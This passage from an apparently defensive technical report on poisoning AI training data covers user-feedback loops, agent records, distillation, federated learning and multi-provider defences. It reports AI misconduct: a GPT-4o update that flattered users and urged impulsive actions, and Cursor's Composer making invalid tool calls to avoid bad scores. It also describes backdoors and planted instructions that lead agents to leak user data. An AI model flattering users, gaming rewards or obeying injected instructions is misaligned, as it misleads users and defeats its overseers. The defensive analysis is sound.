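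OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which honest ratings probably did harm. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that scored its answers. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main signal that had limited this behaviour, and that users' ratings probably made it worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

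This shows that ordinary users' clicks can help change a major model's behaviour, though it wasn't a case of poisoning. Before release, OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. One measure in such trials is the share of thumbs-up ratings, so the check relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers had said it "felt" slightly off.

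Users can also supply feedback without pressing a rating button. Cursor, a code editor, suggests what a programmer might type next and trains on whether the programmer accepts the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is:

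0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show suggestions that people accept more than 25% of the time. If honest programmers accept a bad suggestion 5% of the time and dishonest ones always accept it, the dishonest users would have to make about 21% of the requests where it appears to raise its acceptance rate to 25%. This would be very hard for common code, since the system handles over 400 million requests a day. For a library that only a few hundred people use, it might take a few dozen accounts. The real reward is more complicated, but the example shows why an analyst should look at rarely used parts of a product separately.

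### Tay and the Gmail filter

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a standard example of poisoning by users, though it is unclear how many of its offensive posts came from training and how many from repetition. Tay went online in March 2016 and was posting racist and misogynist messages in less than a day. NCC Group cites it as a successful attack on training data. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up new language from its conversations, but also that it would repeat whatever a user told it to repeat, which a program can do without learning anything. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" on a specific vulnerability but, as The Next Web (2016) pointed out, did not say what the vulnerability was.

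Attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter are better documented. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research, reported that advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to shift the boundary that the filter learns between spam and legitimate mail. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them succeeded, so the case is good evidence only that people try this kind of poisoning.

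In an experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a much smaller filter than Gmail's, useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. They padded spam with ordinary words so that the filter learned to block those words. They could also stop a chosen person from receiving a particular email. A single sender could supply 1% of a small company's mail, but supplying 1% of Gmail's would require an enormous operation.

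### What one user's ratings can teach a language model

A spam report labels an existing message. A chatbot user's power is less obvious, because the model writes the answers and the user only rates them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts and ratings were enough to teach a model something false. Their simulated attacker wrote prompts that sometimes made the model give a false answer, then rated the false answers positively and the true ones negatively.

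They built a set of 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They used it to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement, the trained model chose a false claim about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

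The results were weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, of which up to 40% were poisoned, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. With 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, as only 200 poisoned examples led the model to leave out a standard security check in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency the model already has than to overturn a fact it has learned.

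Adding honest feedback helped little. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. The training method made a larger difference. With DPO, the reported figures were only 11% for the two-option questions and 5% for open questions about the invented animal. The researchers call this comparable to KTO, which seems to overstate the similarity.

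The study used only simulated logs, so it couldn't test safeguards that a commercial developer may have, such as discarding suspicious conversations or giving users' ratings little weight.

### Many accounts and frequent retraining

One patient person could submit a hundred ratings. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute. If the limit is five, the attacker needs 20 accounts to submit the same number. The attacker can buy them, because limits on use across the industry have encouraged what Bursztein describes as a busy black market in accounts and IP addresses. An analyst should therefore ask how hard it is to get an extra account. It is easy if registration is free and requires only an email address, but hard if an employer issues accounts to named members of staff.

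Random sampling can add more protection. Suppose a product collects a million ratings and trains on a random 10,000. An attacker who wants 100 poisoned ratings in the training set has to submit about 10,000, which takes 2,000 accounts at five ratings each. This protection disappears if the developer selects ratings for variety instead, because ratings on unusual subjects are then more likely to be selected, and the attacker can choose an unusual subject.

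Exposure also depends on how often a model is retrained. Most developers release a new language model every few months, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, but Cursor's suggestion model takes a training step every 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release a new version of Composer, its coding agent, as often as every five hours. At that pace, attackers can see the same day whether their ratings worked, and the developer has little time to notice a group of false accounts.

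Fast retraining helps the defender in some ways. Composer trains mostly on reactions to its current version, so an attacker has to keep supplying ratings while honest users push the model back. However, the developer can undo an attack only by returning to a version saved before it.

Cursor tests each new version of Composer for serious declines in performance before release, including on its own coding benchmark. Such tests probably wouldn't reveal a preference for one obscure library. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that when the model earns rewards without doing the work, annoyed users expose the problem. That depends on users wanting good code, and an attacker who had taught the model a bad habit would have no reason to complain.

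The same article describes a data-collection rule that backfired without any attack. Cursor used to discard cases where Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. An analyst reviewing feedback should check which interactions the pipeline discards as well as which it keeps.

### Recorded actions of AI agents

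Developers also train agents on records of earlier work. A record lists what an agent saw at each step, such as a web page, and what it did next. A developer can produce thousands of these records cheaply by having a strong model, the teacher, work through tasks, and can then fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on them. The teacher read pages and used tools that belonged to other people, even though the dataset looks internal because the developer ran the teacher.

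*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines three ways to poison an agent built this way. The attacker could supply poisoned records directly, publish a backdoored base model, or plant instructions in a page or tool that the teacher would use. In the last case, the teacher obeys the instructions and its bad action becomes a training example, which can make the student repeat the action in later tasks.

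The researchers used two benchmarks, one in which agents use software tools to handle customer requests for a shop and another in which they use websites. The attack succeeded if the agent sent private information about the user or the task to the attacker's server. The table shows results for student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| How the poison entered | Benchmark | Poisoned records | Poison rate | Attack success |
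|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied directly | Shop | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Supplied directly | Shop | 80 | 2% | 1% |
| Supplied directly | Shop | 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| Supplied directly | Websites | 454 | 1% | 99% |
| Through a tool the teacher used | Shop | 200 | 5% | 100% |
| Through pages the teacher visited | Websites | 1,242 | 2.3% | 92% |

The shop attack went from almost useless with 80 poisoned records to almost certain to work with 100. A developer who tested a dataset containing 80 poisoned records and found nothing would therefore learn little about whether the next delivery was safe.

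In the tests behind the last two rows, the trigger was the planted instruction itself, so the attacker had to put it in front of the finished agent again. The same instruction already worked on 17% of shop tasks and 41% of website tasks before any poisoned training, and the training made the agents much more likely to follow it. The poison rates are also high for an outsider. Someone who runs one tool that the teacher uses in every task could easily reach 5%, but the owner of one website among thousands probably could not.

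Filtering the records did not solve the problem. On the website benchmark, other models had already checked whether the teacher's actions made sense and kept only high-scoring records. The best of four safety-screening models then caught 69% of the poisoned records, which would leave about 380. That is more than the 225 at which the attack began to have an effect when the researchers supplied poisoned records directly.

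Measuring the agents' ordinary work would have misled a developer too, because the shop agent completed 23% of its tasks before fine-tuning and 44% after training on the poisoned records. The researchers also took an agent poisoned with direct records and trained it further on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Its success at the shop's tasks rose by about ten percentage points, but the backdoor remained almost fully effective. An agent can finish a customer's order and leak the customer's details in the same session, so rewarding finished orders doesn't discourage the leak.

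Fine-tuning on clean data also failed to remove backdoors already in a base model. Attack success stayed above 90% on the shop benchmark and at 100% on the websites. The attacker here supplies a model instead of training data, so an analyst who reviews only the datasets would miss the attack.

### Text generated by another model

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. They use it to give a small model some of the abilities of a larger one. The student may learn from the text the teacher generates, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. If an outside company runs the teacher, that company is a training-data provider. If the developer runs it, anyone who poisoned the teacher's training data may also influence the student.

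A student model can pick up an unwanted trait from its teacher even when all text that mentions the trait has been removed from the training data. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and named the effect *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format. A student trained on the remaining answers then often named owls as its favourite animal, although the word never appeared in its training examples.

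The effect was strongest, and in the original experiments only appeared, when teacher and student came from the same base model. A simplified version of the theory explains why. Suppose both begin with the same internal numbers and the teacher's have then shifted by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output changes by roughly Jd, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the internal numbers. When the student learns to imitate that output, its own numbers move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's shift is:

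d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's shift, or at least not away from it. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the shared starting point matters. It compared students of animal-loving teachers with control students whose teachers had no such preference, using small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median rise in probability among those students.

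| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting numbers, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting numbers and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

So traits can pass between unrelated models, but usually much more weakly. The result in the last row is still above chance, which would rarely have put more than about 4% of those students above every control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a similar explanation for the difference, which is that much of the signal consists of patterns only the same model can use.

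Researchers have disagreed about how fragile subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect vanished when all of a model's parameters were trained instead of using LoRA, and generally faded when the student was tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later adjusted the learning rate for each setting and found a more regular pattern. With about 26,000 examples, a student with the smallest LoRA adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. But full training also passed on the preference when the dataset was far larger. Cautious settings and more data both made the effect stronger, so a developer can't assume that either will help.

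Part of the signal was visible in how often the teacher used each number, though a reviewer who reads one list at a time would not notice it. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared at the same frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and the OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%.

Training on the teacher's probabilities makes inspecting the text even less useful. In one version that Tang and colleagues tested, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores each possible next token. The teacher's preferences passed to the student more consistently this way, and a few hundred different texts had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. The saved text in such a system comes entirely from public documents and the student, so searching it would miss the teacher's influence, which comes through the scores.

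These experiments transferred a harmless love of owls, and they don't establish that a provider could pass on a complicated behaviour through lists of numbers. The limits are looser with ordinary text. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that a hidden preference can pass between different families of models and survive every data filter they tried.

### Federated learning

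In *federated learning*, the training data never reach the developer. A phone keyboard, for example, can learn from what its owner types without sending the messages anywhere. The server sends the current model to a random group of phones. Each phone trains it on local data and returns an update, the difference between the new model and the old one. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and repeats the process. Google has used this method for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for Siri.

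Every participant in federated learning is a provider, and some can do more than supply bad data. Someone who only types misleading text can poison the data on one phone, but someone who controls the phone's software can send back any update, including one large enough to outweigh the honest updates in the average. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, compared the two attacks in a simulation with 80,000 participants, using a backdoor that made a word predictor suggest the attacker's chosen word. The backdoor worked half the time with manipulated updates from 8 participants, while poisoned data alone required 400 participants to achieve the same result.

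The developer can't inspect the data, and often can't inspect individual updates either. An update can reveal what a person typed, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined result. This also hides who sent a malicious update, so the developer may be unable to exclude the person responsible even after discovering a backdoor.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), whose authors include Google researchers, argues that many studies exaggerate the danger. Some assume that attackers control 25% of participants, which for Gboard's roughly one billion installations would mean 250 million phones. The paper studies attacks that try to damage a model indiscriminately. With no defence and 0.1% of participants poisoning their data, accuracy on an image task fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Limiting the size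 of each update, or the amount of data each participant can contribute, removed most of the damage.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different attacks. Bagdasaryan's 8 participants were 0.01% of the total, and they aimed to insert a backdoor without affecting ordinary accuracy. The later study can reassure a developer who mainly worries that a keyboard will stop working. Developers have less reason to be reassured about backdoors, at least in language models, where *FedGraph* (2026) still describes defence in federated fine-tuning as an open problem.

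### Signals in self-generated data

The clearest sign of exposure in an architecture diagram is an arrow from the live product back to training. The diagram may omit it, so the analyst should also look for rating buttons, saved corrections, and any training job that can read the product's logs. The analyst can then ask who could have determined the contents of each field in a training record. For a rated support conversation, this may include both the customer and the supplier whose manual the model read.

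Automatic retraining without a hold is another warning sign. A hold is a delay in which the developer can find false accounts and remove their contributions, much as a developer can wait for Wikipedia's editors to reverse false edits. It works only if someone uses the time to look for those accounts. Developers of systems like Composer can't easily delay the data, because they need reactions to the current version, but they can delay the new model's release. Bursztein suggests using that time to run the old and new versions on the same traffic and examine where they differ, and to test the new version on a fixed set of carefully chosen examples that every version must get right. Users' ratings should not determine the correct answers in that set.

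The analyst should also ask how old a version the developer can restore. OpenAI took about three days from the start of its April 2025 release to recognise the problem, and could then return to the previous version. A developer releasing a new version every five hours would have released about 14 more in that time. If it kept only the last ten, none would predate the fault.

Generated data are a sign of exposure when no record shows which model produced them. A folder named "synthetic" could contain text from the developer's own model, a rival's, or several models that a contractor used without saying so. The record should give the exact version of the model, the instructions it received, and who ran it. An analyst can use the version to check whether the model that generated the data and the model being trained on them share a base model. If they do, removing every mention of a trait from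 the text is weak protection against the trained model acquiring it. For data from agents, the record should also list each website and tool the agent used. Without that list, a developer who learns that one tool was malicious can't tell which of 50,000 examples to remove.

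## Why it matters whether providers' data are pooled

A record of who supplied each example helps a developer remove a bad provider's data once someone has found the poison. Even if nobody has found any, a training procedure can use the record to check whether the providers agree with each other. *Pooling* means merging several providers' data into one training set without using that record, so a developer who pools can't make this check, even if the record still exists.

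### The limit for a single dataset

Suppose the email company trains its spam filter on 1,000 messages, and an attacker wrote 200 of them. Parcel notices make up a quarter of the 800 honest messages, so the dataset contains 200 notices correctly marked "not spam". The attacker's 200 messages are also parcel notices, all marked "spam", so the dataset has equal numbers with each label. If parcel notices really were spam, the attacker could have produced the same dataset by adding 200 marked "not spam". The filter can therefore only guess which label is correct, and a wrong guess makes it misclassify a quarter of all honest mail. Collecting a million messages wouldn't help if the attacker still wrote a fifth of them, because there would be 200,000 parcel notices with each label.

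Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, used this kind of argument to prove a general limit. If an attacker controls a fraction α of the examples, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below:

α / (1 − α)

For α = 20% this is 25%, as in the example. The limit holds for any number of examples and any amount of computing. As a rule of thumb, 90% accuracy requires that less than about 10% of the examples be bad.

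The attacker in that proof gets a random share of the places in the dataset. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) considers a stronger attacker, who sees the honest examples first and chooses which ones to replace. The limit then rises to 2α, or 40% in the example. If parcel notices made up 400 of 1,000 honest messages, the attacker could relabel 200 of them and produce the same tie. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the noise "malicious" when the places are random and "nasty" when the attacker chooses them.

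Both limits apply to models that always give the same answer to the same input. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) calculates how much a model gains by answering at random when the evidence is tied. A filter that blocks a random half of the parcel notices is wrong about half of them whichever label is true, so its error is 12.5% instead of a possible 25%. Against the attacker who chooses what to replace, the best achievable error is 1.5α. It falls to α if the learner also has a trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs, which shows how common each kind of input is. Even with these improvements, every limit still depends on α, and none shrinks as the dataset grows.

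They are also worst cases. The attacker needs a kind of input that is common enough to matter but rare enough that poisoned examples can outnumber honest ones, and most real attackers won't find the ideal one.

### What changes when the learner knows who supplied what

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the same limit applies when the data come from several providers. It assumes N providers with m examples each, of whom k are honest and the rest corrupt. The attacker knows the honest data and the learning algorithm, and can rewrite everything the corrupt providers supply. More than half of the providers must be honest.

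Suppose ten providers supply 10,000 messages each and two of them are corrupt, so that α is again 20%. If parcel notices make up 12.5% of honest mail, the eight honest providers together supply about 10,000 notices marked "not spam". The two corrupt providers add the same number marked "spam", which uses half of their 20,000 messages. In the pooled data, the labels tie as before. But a learner that keeps the providers' data separate gets eight datasets with about 1,250 notices each, all marked "not spam", and two with 5,000 each, all marked "spam", so the providers split eight to two in favour of "not spam".

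With this construction, Konstantinov and colleagues proved that pooling has a floor of its own. For any learner that merges the data first, there is a case in which a perfect model exists but the learner's error exceeds

α / (8(1 − α))

with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however large m is. In the example this is about 3.1%. A wrong guess about the notices would actually cost 12.5%. The general figure is lower because the proof uses loose approximations that also have to work for very small datasets.

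Their algorithm for separate datasets has three steps:

1. **Compare every pair of providers.** For each possible model, take the difference between its error rate on one provider's data and on the other's. The distance between the two providers is the largest such difference.
2. **Keep each provider that is close to at least half of the others.** "Close" means within the distance that chance alone could produce between honest providers.
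3. **Train on all the data from the providers that remain.**

The example has 45 pairs of providers. A model that lets parcel notices through makes no mistakes on the honest providers' notices but disagrees with half of each corrupt provider's messages, so the distance between an honest and a corrupt provider is at least 50 percentage points. Two honest providers differ by about one point. Each honest provider is therefore close to seven of the nine others and is kept. The two corrupt providers are close only to each other, so they are removed.

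A cleverer attacker would make smaller changes to keep its data close to the other providers' data. But because most providers are honest, any provider whose data is close to that of half the others must be close to at least one honest provider, and data that similar to honest data can't raise the average error much. The algorithm works without being given the number of corrupt providers. Its last step also merges data, but only after the comparison has used the record of which provider supplied which data.

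### How much the separation gains

The *excess error* is the gap between the trained model and the best model of its kind. With separate datasets it falls roughly in proportion to:

1/√(km) + α/√m

The left-hand term is the error a learner could achieve with all the honest data and no attacker. The right-hand term is the error the attack adds. Both shrink as providers supply more examples, so the error no longer has a floor.

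For the ten providers, the formula gives 1/√80,000 + 0.2/√10,000, or about 0.55%. Because the formula leaves out constants and logarithms, comparing this figure with the pooled floor of 3.1% doesn't show that separation cuts the error to a sixth. Konstantinov and colleagues also give a full version, and the table shows what it guarantees with 95% probability, still without the terms that depend on the model's complexity.

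| Examples per provider | Pooled floor | Separate, simplified formula | Separate, with constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1% | 0.55% | 6.5% |
| 43,000 | 3.1% | 0.27% | 3.1% |
| 100,000 | 3.1% | 0.18% | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1% | 0.06% | 0.65% |

With 10,000 examples per provider, the theorems don't prove that separation beats pooling. They start to do so at about 43,000, and the threshold is higher once the complexity terms are included. For a large neural network, those terms would usually be too big for the guarantee to give a useful number. The qualitative result still applies in practice: more data from the same providers can reduce the attacker's influence only if the learning algorithm has a record of which provider supplied each example.

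Even an honest company with its own clean data can gain from sharing with others, some of whom may be malicious, provided that somebody compares the contributions before training. Under the formula, learning only from one trusted provider's 10,000 honest examples gives a rate of 1/√10,000, or 1%, compared with 0.55% for all ten providers with two of them corrupt.

All this assumes that the attacker's two providers are fixed in advance. An attacker who can inspect all ten datasets before choosing which two to corrupt is harder to resist, and the proved rate for the example rises to about 1%. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that this increase comes from their method of proof, not the attack itself.

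### When honest providers differ or one attacker has many names

The comparison treats each name as a separate provider, so it fails if one attacker can appear as several. Suppose six of the ten providers belong to the same person. The algorithm would keep those six, because each is close to five of the nine others, and remove the honest four, because each is close to only three. It would then train only on the poisoned data. This is a serious problem wherever accounts are easy to create, and it can also arise with respectable vendors. Two companies that hire the same subcontractor are one provider for this purpose if the subcontractor writes the examples.

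Honest providers must also draw their data from the same distribution. However, hospitals see different patients, and a vendor of legal questions supplies very different data from a vendor of poems. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a result by Qiao that when providers have different inputs but agree on the right labels, a learner can robustly train a separate model for each provider, but not a single model for all of them.

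Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, point out that pooling very different datasets biases the model, but training on each one alone makes no use of what they have in common. One compromise is to give every provider a suspicion score and drop the outliers. They show that in a simple test case, where each provider's data give a noisy estimate of d numbers, the worst-case error of this method is about √d times the theoretical minimum, or 100 times when d is 10,000.

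This is probably because, when many numbers must be estimated, honest providers' estimates land far apart by chance. A group of corrupt providers can stay within that normal distance and all push in the same direction. Tian and colleagues propose a method that examines the providers' gradients (the adjustments each provider's data would make to the model) together instead of one by one, and it nearly reaches the minimum. Their proof needs mathematical conditions that large neural networks don't generally meet.

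### Why a rare trigger can escape

The guarantee concerns average error, which a backdoor barely affects. The comparison between providers would probably miss the poison as well. In the example, the proof allows honest providers to differ by about 7 percentage points. A corrupt provider who alters 250 of its 10,000 messages changes any model's error on that provider's data by at most 2.5 points, so it would normally pass. The language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo needed even fewer poisoned examples, between 50 and 90. A stricter threshold would help a little, but honest providers differ by around one point by chance, which is equivalent to 100 messages.

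Konstantinov and colleagues proved a related limit for rare inputs of any kind. Suppose a kind of message appears only about once in all 100,000 messages. A corrupt provider can copy the whole dataset of the honest provider who has that message and change only its label. The learner then has two datasets that differ only in that label, and it can't tell which is the original. If a share α of providers is corrupt and each provider supplies m examples, an attacker can do this to inputs rarer than about α/(2m), or 1 in 100,000 here. Adding more providers doesn't lower this threshold if the corrupt share stays the same, but getting more examples from each provider does.

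### Testing each provider's effect on the model

Searching all possible models for the largest difference isn't practical for most systems. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler method, which assumes that providers can't forge the record of where their data came from. The developer groups the data by a feature in that record, such as the device or account that produced them, then trains one model with each group and one without it. If the model without the group does better on a small set of trusted examples, the developer removes the group.

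An older method, Reject on Negative Impact, tests examples one at a time. A single poisoned example among 1,000 changes the accuracy too little to measure, but 100 from the same device may change it measurably. Grouping examples by device also needs far fewer training runs, since the developer trains once per device instead of once per example.

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on small classifiers with simulated devices, each of which supplied either only legitimate data or only poisoned data. The table shows average accuracy when each device supplied 50 examples.

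| Share of devices compromised | No defence | Examples tested one at a time | Examples grouped by device | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 40% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

Without grouping, the model did no better than a coin toss, which would achieve 50%. Grouping recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, and with 10% of the devices compromised it did slightly worse than no defence at all. A likely cause is that wrongly removing an honest device discards all 50 of its examples.

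The number of trusted examples mattered too. In one test with two corrupt devices and ten honest ones, the method needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and was nearly perfect with 280. When the task was to tell handwritten fours from zeros, 90 were enough for a large improvement.

A developer without trusted examples can hold back half of each provider's data for testing. To test a provider, it has to remove that provider's data from both the training half and the test half. In a simulation, removing the corrupt provider's data only from training lowered accuracy from 82% to 78%, which made the provider look honest. Accuracy fell because the model trained on the poison did better on the poisoned examples still in the test set. Removing the data from both halves raised accuracy from 82% to 93% and exposed the provider. Developers can't do this with pooled data,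 because nobody can tell which test examples came from the suspect.

These experiments cover only attacks that lower overall accuracy, on models that train in seconds. Pretraining a large language model again for each provider would cost far too much, but five extra runs may be affordable for a fine-tuning set from five vendors.

### Providers who work together

Testing providers one at a time can go wrong when two of them cooperate. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* describes a simulation of this. Device A supplied poison that shifted the model's dividing line between two classes, and device B supplied points whose labels fit only the shifted line. When A's data was removed, the line moved back towards its correct position, B's points in the test set counted as errors, and accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, so device A seemed to be helping. A similar trick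 can make an honest device look poisoned.

Their remedy is to check the remaining devices again after each removal. Device B's points look like ordinary poison, so the method removes B first and then finds A. With k devices, this takes up to about k² training runs instead of k. It works only while most of the data is clean. With no trusted examples, the method stopped helping once 25% of the data was poisoned.

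A backdoor can be hard to trace when two vendors both supply poisoned examples. Suppose it needs 250 poisoned examples to work. If each vendor supplies 300, the backdoor still works after either vendor's data is removed, so neither vendor appears responsible. If each supplies 150, removing either vendor's data disables the backdoor, but a model trained on only one vendor's data would seem clean. A developer who suspects that providers are cooperating should therefore test both ways, by leaving each provider out and by training on each provider alone. Either test is useful only if the developer can recognise the backdoor when it's present.

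*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows that two files can each pass inspection separately and still do harm together. The files accompany a finished model: one is a program that prepares its prompts and processes its answers, and the other contains settings. A malicious developer can write them so that they alter the model's answers only in combination. The attack worked on all 15 systems tested, but it isn't evidence that judging data providers one at a time fails, because one person supplies both files and the attack doesn't change the training data or the model's weights.

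The defence also differs. A cryptographic signature on the complete, trusted package blocks the attack because nobody can then swap in altered files unnoticed. Signing a training set wouldn't reveal that two of its providers had cooperated, because their poison would already be in it when the developer signed.

### Keeping providers apart when training a language model

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of agreement between providers to fine-tuning. The method trains a separate copy of the base model on each provider's data. The copies then jointly write new answers to all the providers' prompts, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on those answers.

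The copies write each answer one token at a time. In the simplest version, the score of each possible next token is the lowest probability that any copy gives it:

score(v) = min(π₁(v), π₂(v), …)

The scores are then scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose one vendor has taught its copy to recommend a brand, and that copy gives the brand's name a 40% chance of coming next, while another vendor's copy gives it 1%. Taking the lowest value gives the name a score of 1% before scaling, whereas averaging would give it about 20%, so each provider in effect has a veto. Narang and colleagues prove that a common alternative, a penalty for straying too far from any of the copies, only averages them in some way, so about half of a small increase introduced by one of two providers can survive.

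The tests of the method used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, both datasets taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each also taught it a different unwanted opening word. In another, the datasets carried hidden preferences for pandas or eagles in lists of numbers, as in subliminal learning. The final models kept the shared habit and largely lost the unwanted ones. In a more practical test, the method reduced unsafe medical advice while preserving the model's ability to work out what a user was asking for.

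The veto should in principle also weaken a backdoor that only one provider planted, since the other copies never learned to respond to the trigger. These three experiments don't test that, because their unwanted behaviours appear without a secret trigger.

The method requires a record of who supplied what, and more providers must teach the wanted behaviour than any unwanted one. If only one vendor teaches the model to read medical billing codes, a strict veto removes that skill along with the poison. A looser version accepts behaviour that enough of the copies share, but this lowers the number of providers an attacker has to control. Each provider also needs its own copy of the model, which is manageable for a handful of vendors but unworkable for millions of websites.

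### Signals of pooling in a design

On a data-flow diagram, pooling appears as arrows from several providers meeting in one store, with a single arrow from there to training. To check whether the record of which provider supplied which data has survived, the analyst can ask an engineer to rebuild the training set without one named provider. If nobody can do this, the record is gone. Even with the record intact, the developer is still pooling unless some step before training compares the providers or tests their effect.

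Deduplication often erases the record of which vendors supplied an answer, without anyone noticing. When three vendors supply the same answer to the same question, the program keeps one copy, usually with one vendor's name. This removes the evidence that three vendors agreed, which supported the answer. The program can instead keep one copy and list all three names.

The number of independent providers covering each task also matters. With only one, there is nothing to compare its data against. With two, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which provider is responsible. Outvoting one corrupt provider takes at least three, and works only if the other two are honest and do comparable work. A developer that buys each task from a different specialist may have ten providers and still be unable to check any of them against another.

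For web data, the website is rarely a useful unit of comparison. LAION-400M has about 70 images per domain on average, too few to distinguish a poisoned site from an unusual one, and an attacker can register as many domains as they can pay for. Larger groups work better if they are based on how an attacker would get in. A developer could compare pages with open comment forms to pages without them, or domains that have recently changed owner to those that haven't.

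## What provenance records and poison checks can show

The records that let a developer compare providers can also expose tampering and help the developer clean up after an attack. They can't show that a provider was honest when it wrote the data, so developers also check the data themselves and the trained model.

### Hashes, signatures and lineage logs

A hash lets a developer confirm that a file has not changed since the hash was computed. A digital signature also identifies the supplier, who signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A lineage log records what happened to the data, such as who wrote each example, which program removed duplicates and when somebody corrected a label.

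| Record | Where it belongs in the data flow | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | At every handover, and again just before training | Nobody has changed the file since somebody computed the hash | Whether somebody poisoned the file earlier |
| Signature | On delivery, and on every later revision | The holder of a particular key vouched for this version | Whether the signer was honest, knew what the file contained, or had lost the key to a thief |
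| Lineage log | From the first author to the training job | The steps that people and programs recorded | Steps that nobody recorded, and entries that were false from the start |

Suppose a bank fine-tunes its chatbot on question-and-answer examples from a vendor. The March delivery contains 2,000 examples. One of the vendor's workers, number 417 in its records, wrote 100 of them to make the chatbot recommend a particular savings account whenever a customer mentions retirement. The account exists and the answers read well, so a reviewer approves them. The vendor's software logs who wrote and reviewed each example and computes the file's hash, and the vendor signs the hash.

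The bank's checks all succeed. The hash matches because nobody changed the file after the vendor computed the hash, and the signature is valid because the vendor signed the file. The log is complete and accurate, since worker 417 wrote those answers and the reviewer approved them. The data passes all these checks but contains 100 poisoned examples, which is more than Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and the bank then trains on it.

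If an intruder had added the same 100 examples after the vendor signed the file, the records would have revealed the change. The records will also help if somebody later exposes worker 417, because the log shows everything else that person wrote.

### Signed records for datasets and models

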